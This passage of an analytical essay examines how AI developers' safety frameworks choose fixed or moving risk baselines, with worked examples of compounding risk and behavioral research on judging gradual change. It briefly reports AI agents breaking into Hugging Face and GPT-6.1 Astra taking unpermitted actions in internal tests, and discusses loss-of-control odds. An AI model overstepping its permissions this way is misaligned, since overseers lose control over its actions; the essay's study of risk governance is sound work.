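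*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) names these two baselines. A pre-AI baseline is fixed and leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by allowing only 2023-level technology, though the name is loose because GPT-4 came out that year. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, so it moves as each riskier model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the policies did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

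Developers have a practical reason to measure marginal risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so their absolute probability is hard to estimate, but a comparison can be informative even when that probability is uncertain. This applies to either baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), for example, first estimates how likely a harmful scenario is without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimates how much the models add. It notes that loss of control over an AI system has no such baseline. Without AI that risk doesn't exist, so all of it counts as added.

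A limit on added risk can also be expressed as either an absolute amount or a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends absolute amounts. A 5% increase means 50,000 more deaths a year if a danger already kills a million people a year, but only one more death every two years if it kills ten people a year.

### Ten releases

Suppose a developer refuses any model that raises risk by more than 15% over the model before it. It then makes ten releases, each of which raises risk by 10%. With the starting risk set at 100, the series runs as follows:

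| Release | Rise over the previous release | Points added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.0 | 110 |
| 5 | 10% | 14.6 | 161 |
| 6 | 10% | 16.1 | 177 |
| 7 | 10% | 17.7 | 195 |
| 8 | 10% | 19.5 | 214 |
| 10 | 10% | 23.6 | 259 |

Every release passes, but the total is more than double its starting value by the eighth release and ends at about 2.6 times that value. A limit of 200, measured from the start, would have stopped the series after seven releases.

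The developer applies the same single-step rule as the resident who accepted every night flight, except that its steps grow. The tenth release adds more than twice as many points as the first and still counts as a 10% rise. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily make risk grow exponentially in this way. Its strongest objection is to comparing a developer's new open-weights release with its previous one. Anyone can download an open-weights model, so the developer can't take it back if the total risk is too high.

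Setting the limit in points would help a little. With a limit of 15 points per release, the developer would have to refuse the sixth model, when the total stood at 161. But it could release a slightly weaker model that added 14 points, and then another, so the total would grow more slowly but still have no upper bound.

The result also depends on whose previous model is the baseline. Suppose two developers take turns releasing models, and each new model is 10% riskier than the riskiest one available. Each model is then 21% riskier than its developer's last one, so it would fail a 15% limit on added risk if compared with that model but pass if compared with the competitor's. With five developers taking turns, each model would be 61% riskier than its developer's last one and would still pass if compared with the riskiest one available.

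These figures assume that nothing offsets the increases. If better safeguards cut the risk by 10% with each release, the total would fall slightly, to about 90 after ten releases.

Risk builds up when a rule combines a moving baseline with an allowance for some increase at each step. Williams and colleagues describe a principle in European transport regulation that has no such allowance and requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Its baseline also moves, but only towards safety. The first of the ten releases would have failed this test.

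### The wording of the frameworks

Many AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out how they will test models for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards they will add at certain levels of capability. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organizations with such a framework in October 2025. At least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

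Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) contains both kinds of baseline. Its thresholds for dangerous capabilities are mostly fixed. A model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. A model that speeds up AI research reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Without the 2024 baseline, a new model might never reach High, because researchers who already had good AI assistants would gain little from a slightly better one.

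The cybersecurity thresholds describe what a model can do, without reference to a particular year. One way for a model to reach the High threshold is to be able to automate whole cyber operations against "reasonably hardened targets". This criterion doesn't depend on other models, though it could become harder to meet as defenders improve their systems.

OpenAI uses a different baseline to decide whether its safeguards are sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The other developer's release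 does not affect whether OpenAI's own model counts as dangerous.

A developer can change a fixed baseline when it revises its framework. In May 2026, OpenAI said in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document on its legal duties, that it would continue to use and develop the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates to December 2023, because it no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building. The new version could keep 2021 as the comparison year or replace it with a later one. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above High, and still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

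Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, did not mention risk relative to competitors. According to Williams and colleagues, version 2, from February 2025, made adoption of its protocols depend partly on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Version 3.0, from September 2025, dropped that line. It still allows weaker security for a model whose capabilities do not differ meaningfully from those of less secure public models, on the reasoning that a thief would gain little beyond what he could already get elsewhere.

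Anthropic's early policy used a pre-AI baseline for misuse. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes its original definition of the third safety level, which covered systems that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with "non-AI baselines (e.g. search engines or textbooks)". Earlier versions of the policy also measured change from the last full assessment, rather than the last release, to decide whether a model needed another. In the ten-release example, requiring a full assessment after every 30% rise since the last one would mean assessing the third, sixth and ninth models, while requiring one only after a 30% rise over the previous release would mean assessing none.

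In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Version 2.2, from May 2025, kept this clause. A reader who compared version 2.2 only with the October 2024 text would find no change in the clause and would miss how much broader a rare exception had become since 2023.

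Version 3.0 replaced these rules on February 24, 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A pause therefore depends on whether Anthropic is far enough ahead of its competitors, as well as on how dangerous the model is.

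The next table gives the operative words of several frameworks, most of them from the excerpts that Williams and colleagues collected.

| Framework | Operative words | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), biological threshold | "baseline of tools available in 2021" | Fixed |
| Same, safeguards | "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" | Includes competitors' models |
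| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025), security | "meaningfully different from other publicly available models" | Includes competitors' models |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025, since replaced), safeguards | "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" | Includes competitors' models |
| Meta (February 2025), critical threshold | "would not occur without this particular model" | Includes competitors' models |
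| Microsoft (February 2025), capability assessment | "including currently available open-weights models" | Includes competitors' models |
| Amazon (February 2025), biological and cyber thresholds | "other publicly available research or existing tools" | Unclear whether it includes AI models |

Meta's wording may be the most permissive. If two models could each enable an attack, neither would be necessary for it, so on a literal reading neither would meet the threshold. Williams and colleagues say it's unclear how Meta applies the threshold in practice.

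None of these phrases contains a number like the 15% in the example. "Meaningfully" and "small" let the developer decide how large a step it may take, and an outsider can't check whether it has kept to the limit. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on how well they defined the maximum risk the company would accept in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), and all scored below 25%. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice, however, agree to set measurable thresholds of acceptable risk for each systemic risk they identify, according to the passage quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

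### The case for a moving baseline

A developer's decision about a release can change only the risk that the release adds. In the cyberattack example, withholding the new model would reduce the risk from 2% to 1.8%. The risk would not fall to 1%, its level in a world without AI, because the other models would still be available. A developer that attributed the whole increase from 1% to 2% to its own model would overstate the risk the model adds.

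Anthropic and OpenAI both argued that if someone else has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, strict safeguards on a second model may prevent little harm. Those safeguards still take money and time, and they can make a model less useful. A cautious company might then lose customers to a reckless one without making anyone safer. Williams and colleagues note that this last reason is not stated openly in the frameworks, and that a reputation for safety can also attract customers.

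A fixed baseline can even block an improvement. Suppose a company's current model adds 20 points of risk compared with a world without AI, and its replacement, which has better safeguards, would add 15. A limit of 10 points over the pre-AI baseline would stop the replacement and leave people using the more dangerous model. A comparison with the current model would favor the switch. (The company could also withdraw the old model and release nothing, which would be safer still.)

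Some biologists reason similarly. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk, whereas work on a new pathogen creates a new risk. But Williams and colleagues point out that these laboratories, unlike AI developers, are strictly regulated. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor's planes had killed more people.

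### A total that nobody approved

When many developers reason this way, they can together produce a risk that none of them would have accepted as a whole. Suppose five developers are each deciding whether to release a model with an independent 20% chance of causing the same disaster, and each will release its model if that adds no more than 10 percentage points to the total risk.

| Other developers expected to release | Risk without one's own model | Risk with it | Points added |
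|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 20 |
| 1 | 20% | 36% | 16 |
| 2 | 36% | 48.8% | 12.8 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 59.0% | 10.2 |
| 4 | 59.0% | 67.2% | 8.2 |

A developer that expects to be the only one to release won't release. But if each expects the other four to release, each finds that its own model adds only 8.2 percentage points to the risk, so all five release and the risk reaches 67%. The five contributions add up to only 41 points, so a regulator who summed the developers' own figures would underestimate the total. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, as it is for Kőszegi and Rabin's shopper, who buys the shoes only if she expected to.

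*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that if a developer's estimate accounts for the systems it expects from competitors, each company may behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will.

Williams and colleagues compare this with a legal problem. A worker developed cancer after working at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them was enough to cause it. Each mining company can truthfully say that he would have become ill without its mine. If that were a defense, nobody would be responsible for an illness that all five mines helped to cause. Courts in some jurisdictions therefore hold each company liable. Developers who used the same defense might also be found liable.

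The argument for lowering safeguards also assumes that a second dangerous model adds little to the first. How plausible this is depends on the kind of risk:

- For deliberate misuse, attackers must know about the more dangerous model and be able to switch to it easily. It must also give them no extra advantage to use both. Williams and colleagues think the first two conditions are questionable and the third unlikely to hold, since models with different strengths can be more harmful in combination.
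- For accidents, the harm grows with the number of users. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice in one conversation in 100,000, then 10 million conversations produce 100 cases. A competitor that lowers its safeguards to the same level and has 20 million conversations adds another 200.
- For loss of control, each model is another chance for something to go wrong. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping control, two independent ones have a chance of almost 2%, and ten have a chance of 9.6%. The increase would be smaller if the models shared the same flaws and so tended to fail together, but larger if escaped systems helped each other.

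The argument is strongest for information or abilities that people can already get easily and in full elsewhere. It is weak for accidents and even weaker for loss of control.

Companies that underrate their competitors' safeguards could keep weakening their own. Suppose two companies each have safeguards that deserve 80 points out of 100. Each wants to stay 5 points ahead of the other, but underrates the other's safeguards by 10. Both believe the other is at 70, so they relax their own to 75. At the next review, both believe the other is at 65 and go down to 70. This could continue indefinitely, with each company believing it is more careful than the other.

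OpenAI's requirement to rigorously confirm the facts should prevent this, if the company can meet it. But developers may keep some of their safeguards secret, and the frameworks don't explain how a company would test a competitor's. Developers have difficulty judging even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model required the stronger protections it was applying.

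### Deliberate policy or bias?

A developer can choose a moving baseline without having grown used to the added risk. A company head might know that the tenth release would bring total risk to 259, and approve it because refusing would still leave the total at 236. Someone who has adapted to the earlier increases might approve the same release because 236 now feels normal. Both reach the same decision, so the choice of baseline is not by itself evidence of status quo bias or a shifted reference point.

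The frameworks contain some evidence of deliberate choice. OpenAI set conditions for relaxing its safeguards and promised to announce any decision to do so. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to reduce it. Companies that had lost track of the overall risk would have little reason to make such promises.

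Competition is another explanation. A company might prefer that everyone keep to a limit measured from 2021, but be unwilling to keep to it alone and lose customers to competitors. An agreement or a regulator might solve that problem, but better awareness of the total change since 2021 would not.

Williams and colleagues describe how risk could rise gradually, through a "boiling frog" effect in which small increases go unnoticed and accumulate, or suddenly, when one company abandons a safety norm and the others quickly follow. Neither kind of rise depends on anyone failing to notice it. Risk could rise gradually in the example with five companies even if every developer knew the final figure.

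The evidence of bias would be stronger if a safety team meant to compare models with the tools of 2021 but rated an unchanged model as less dangerous each year. Chatbot users' ratings of unchanged models did drift over time, but those users were judging quality and became stricter. None of the frameworks shows whether safety teams' ratings drift too.

A deliberate policy could still encourage bias in other people. If a company reports only how each model compares with the last, its board, its regulators and the public may see ten increases of 10% but never the combined rise to 259% of the starting level. They may adapt to each new level because nobody shows them the original one. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they are using and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

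### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers don't always approve the next model release. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relays that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. It shelved the release in September because the model sometimes did things in internal tests that it had no permission to do. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI explains that it held the model back to meet its safety standards.

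OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 with a standard and gave up a planned release. It had begun to release GPT-6 Astra only weeks before. If the company had come to accept whatever its latest model did as normal, and had asked only whether the next one was a small step beyond it, it might well have approved GPT-6.1.

But it isn't clear from the decision which baseline OpenAI would use over a long series of releases. If GPT-6.1 stayed within its limits less reliably than GPT-6, it would also have compared badly with the previous model. The company was also under unusual pressure after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. A better test would be a model that was only slightly riskier than the last but took total risk past a limit set years earlier.

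The rating of GPT-6 Astra comes closer to that test. OpenAI rated it Critical because, with suitable tools and access, it could discover and exploit new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems with little human direction. That threshold describes an ability, so the model would have crossed it however small its advance on the previous one. OpenAI still released the model. Its framework requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model, including during development, but allows release once OpenAI judges those safeguards sufficient. The fixed threshold therefore triggered extra safeguards without limiting the total risk.

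## Methods for comparing with a fixed earlier state

Even when a rule names a fixed baseline, the people applying it may still judge each step against the last one. A safety team that must compare a new model with the tools of 2021 needs a way to keep those tools in mind. It could put the two states side by side, add up the whole series of changes, or draw the change so that it stands out. Researchers have tested all three methods, though mostly for other purposes.

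### Two options side by side

People often judge an option differently when they see it next to another than when they see it alone. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues call these situations joint and separate evaluation in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (1999).

In one experiment, students imagined hiring a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the required language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered the more experienced one a higher salary, $33,200 compared with $31,200. Among students who saw only one candidate, those who saw the more experienced one offered $26,800, and those who saw the other offered $32,700.

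Hsee and colleagues explain that the students knew what a good grade average was, but had no idea whether 70 programs was a lot until they saw someone with 10. If this is right, telling people what counts as a lot should have the same effect as showing them a second option. An experiment with 202 students tested this with two CD players. One held 5 discs and had a distortion of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. Some students also learned that distortion usually ranges from 0.002% to 0.012%. These are the average prices they would pay:

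| What students saw | 5 discs, better sound | 20 discs, worse sound |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | $228 | $204 |
| One player | $212 | $256 |
| Both players, with the usual range | $222 | $186 |
| One player, with the usual range | $222 | $177 |

Once students knew the range, they valued the better sound more even when they saw only one player. So people may not need to see the earlier state if a scale shows them how far the present state is from it.

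Another experiment in the review comes closer to testing a series of changes. People judged two salaries over four years, a higher one that fell and a lower one that rose. They slightly preferred the higher salary when they saw both, but favored the rising one when they judged each alone. A person who sees only one series can easily tell whether it is rising or falling, but may not know whether its level is high or low.

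Side-by-side comparison gives people an external reference point, so it should help most when they have forgotten the starting state or never knew it. Residents who can't say whether 55 decibels is loud could listen to a recording of the town at night from twenty years ago and then to one from last night.

However, people who see two options together must still decide how much change to accept. Voters on Chatbot Arena always saw two answers together. In 2024, they recognized the stronger model as reliably as before but rejected both answers more often.

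Comparing options side by side does not always produce the better judgment. In a dispute between neighbors, 75% of participants who compared two settlements preferred getting $600 while the neighbor got $800 over getting $500 each. When people rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split as more acceptable. Someone who cares about fairness might stand by the separate ratings.

Most of these choices were hypothetical. The effect also extends beyond products and salaries to gambles. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* reports that people preferred high-variance gambles when they judged each gamble separately and low-variance gambles when they judged them together.

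### The series as a whole

*Choice Bracketing* (Read, Loewenstein and Rabin, 1999) distinguishes broad bracketing, in which people assess the consequences of many choices together, from narrow bracketing, in which they consider each choice in isolation. The resident who accepts twenty night flights one by one is bracketing narrowly.

Narrow bracketing seems to be common. Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, had subjects divide money between investments, divide money between people, or shop. Depending on the task, 40% to 43% of subjects made choices consistent with narrow bracketing and 0% to 16% made choices consistent with broad bracketing. After allowing for how precise each model's predictions were, narrow bracketing best described 74% of subjects.

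*An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods* (Gneezy and Potters, 1997) is the best-known attempt to change how people bracket outcomes. In each of nine rounds, participants could bet some of their money on a gamble with a one-third chance of winning 2.5 times the stake and a two-thirds chance of losing it. One group decided how much to bet and saw the result every round, while the other decided for three rounds at a time and saw the three results together. The group that saw its results every round took less risk.

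Loss aversion can explain this. The gamble returns almost 17% on average, but a single bet loses two times in three. Three equal bets lose money overall only if all of them fail, which happens 30% of the time. Ignoring diminishing sensitivity and probability weighting, a person refuses a single bet if her loss-aversion coefficient is above 1.25, but refuses three together only if it is above 1.56. With a coefficient of 1.31, the average that Walasek and colleagues found, she would refuse each bet offered separately but accept all three together.

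In 2017 Beshears and colleagues did not find this effect with smaller, more realistic returns, but Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024), in *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, found it in the original design and five variants with 2,245 students. The difference between the groups was 0.45 standard deviations in the original design and between 0.27 and 0.42 in the variants. In the most realistic variant, students who decided for three rounds at a time invested 12 percentage points more of their money. Gneezy, Kapteyn and Potters (2003), in *Evaluation Periods and Asset Prices in a Market Experiment*, also found that risky assets sold for more when traders received information less often and could change their portfolios less often.

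In the original design, the group with blocks of three both made decisions and saw results less often. *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion* (2026) varied these two factors separately in two large studies and concluded that the frequency of decisions causes the effect. If this also holds for other kinds of gradual change, an annual summary of the total may have little effect unless people approve or refuse several steps at once.

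In these experiments, broad bracketing made people accept more risk because the series of gambles was favorable. *Is broad bracketing always better?* (Webb and Shu, 2017) also tested unfavorable series. In one example, participants could take a certain loss of $2 or play a gamble 60 times, with a 10% chance of winning 25 cents and a 90% chance of losing 10 cents on each play, for an average total loss of about $4. The 144 participants mostly chose to gamble when they read descriptions of losing gambles like this one, but mostly chose the smaller certain loss when they saw a chart of the possible totals. With favorable gambles, the chart made them more willing to play.

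Encouragingly, the chart did more than make people more cautious. It worked out the totals, which people had not done for themselves even though the written description gave the number of rounds. In a second study, Webb and Shu drew every round as a block of colored dots to emphasize the repetition. They concluded that the benefit came mainly from showing the totals.

Broad bracketing changes the rule that lets each small step pass by judging the steps together. If the resident had to vote on all twenty flights at once, she would compare a total harm of 100 with her limit of 40 and refuse. But she can do this only if she knows that twenty flights are coming, and the airport may not have planned that far ahead.

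She also has to measure harm from the same starting point each time. Suppose the airport proposes flights in blocks of seven, and each block does 35 units of harm. If she compares each block with the latest state, it falls under her limit of 40, and her baseline moves by a whole block at a time.

Read and colleagues also argue that narrow bracketing sometimes leads to better decisions. For instance, a writer daunted by a whole book may get more done by thinking only about today's page.

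### A gradual change that looks like a switch

In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues tested whether graphing the same trend differently makes a stronger impression. They told 799 Americans about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake for skating. About half saw a graph of average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019, and the others saw one showing only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers matched the graphs in pairs so that the trends were equally strong.

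On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the temperatures rated the effect of climate change on the town 6.6 on average, and those who saw the lake record rated it 7.5. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports the difference as 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.54. People who saw the lake record even perceived a larger change in temperature than those who saw the temperatures.

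The effect appeared again in a replication with 440 people and in another experiment with 301 people, where the temperature graph included a trend line. It also appeared with records from five real lakes, where the average ratings were 6.7 and 7.8.

Liu and colleagues think the lake record creates an illusion of a sudden shift. In a further experiment with 398 people, both trends were steady, but 73% of those who saw the lake record thought the pattern changed at some point, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. People who perceived a shift also rated the impact higher.

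But the illusion probably explains only part of the effect. The average ratings in this experiment differed by about 0.77 points. People who perceived a shift gave ratings roughly 0.8 points higher, and the share who perceived one was 17 percentage points larger in the lake group, so the illusion accounts for only about 0.14 points of the difference. The lake record may also be easier to read, or people may care more about losing their skating than about a few degrees. Hsee and colleagues' work suggests another reason, which is that people can usually judge a yes-or-no fact on its own, while few know whether a rise of three degrees is large.

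This method could help people notice a change whose steps are too small to see. Both graphs showed the early years, so comparing them doesn't test a fixed baseline against a moving one. Participants also saw eighty winters in about two minutes, while residents of a real town live through them one at a time and may get used to each.

The result also depends on where the threshold lies. If winters warm from 10°F to 15°F, the lake may still freeze every year, and its freeze record will show no change. The same five degrees of warming near the freezing point could make the ice disappear. AI developers' capability thresholds have the same weakness, since models can improve a great deal below a threshold without crossing it. A graph that raises concern by making a steady trend look sudden does so partly by misleading people.

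### The costs of a fixed baseline

A method may preserve a starting state that no longer matters to the decision. For example, a resident might compare tonight with the nights before the airport was built. If nobody can close the airport, this comparison won't help her choose between nine flights and ten.

The choice of baseline can also be arbitrary or self-serving. Suppose an airport had 12 night flights in 2005, 4 in 2012 and 9 today. The airport can truthfully say that night flights have fallen by a quarter since 2005, and its opponents that night flights have more than doubled since 2012. A moving baseline leaves less room for this, because people can usually agree on what the latest state was.

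Hsee and colleagues show how much the choice of comparison can matter. They asked 294 students to rate a university applicant from 0 to 10 based on a fictional test. A score of 1,100 received an average rating of 5.1 when students knew nothing else about the test, 4.6 when they knew the average score was 1,250, and 3.0 when they knew that scores ranged from 1,100 to 1,400. An organization can limit its own influence on the comparison by choosing the baseline before it knows the results and explaining the choice.

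A fixed baseline can also make a beneficial change look alarming. Suppose a hospital once performed 1,000 operations a year with 10 deaths, and now performs 6,000 with 30 deaths. Deaths have tripled, but the risk of death per operation has halved, and many of the additional patients might have died without surgery. The hospital would need to report the risk per operation and the number of patients it helped, as well as total deaths.

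### Reporting both the latest step and the total

Some of these problems disappear if people see both the latest change and the cumulative one. The next table gives both figures for a town where each night flight does 5 units of harm.

| What the airport has done | Latest change in harm | Total change in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Added its first flight | +5 | +5 |
| Added its twentieth flight | +5 | +100 |
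| Added twenty flights, then none this year | 0 | +100 |
| Added twenty flights, then removed four | −20 | +80 |

The town needs the total to distinguish the first flight from the twentieth, and the latest change to see whether the airport is still adding flights. With both figures, it could refuse any step of 6 or more and any step, however small, that takes the total above 40.

The town would still have to decide what to do when the figures conflict. Removing four flights is an improvement, but the total would still be twice the limit. A strict limit on the total would block the removal, just as a similar limit could stop an AI company from replacing a model with a safer one. The town could avoid this by applying the limit only to steps that increase the total.

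Reporting both figures also doesn't settle which year to count from, how much total harm is acceptable, or whether the benefits justify that harm. If how often people make decisions affects their choices more than the information they receive, they may read both figures and still approve the next small step.

### Application to AI risk

These experiments asked people about job candidates, products, gambles and winters, so they don't show how large the effects would be for AI risk. People can observe whether a lake freezes, but the added risk from an AI model is usually an uncertain estimate. People who distrust the estimate may ignore it, whatever baseline it is compared with. Unchanged models can serve as a fixed baseline for answer quality, as in the Chatbot Arena study, but these comparisons don't measure how much risk people will accept.

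Researchers could test the methods by describing the same new model to three groups and asking each whether the company should release it. One group would learn how much the model adds to the risk from the previous release, another would learn how much risk has grown since 2021, and the third would learn both. Some versions of the test should describe a model whose safeguards reduce the total risk. If seeing the change since 2021 made people less willing to release that model too, the fixed baseline would be making them more alarmed without helping them tell a harmful step from a beneficial one.
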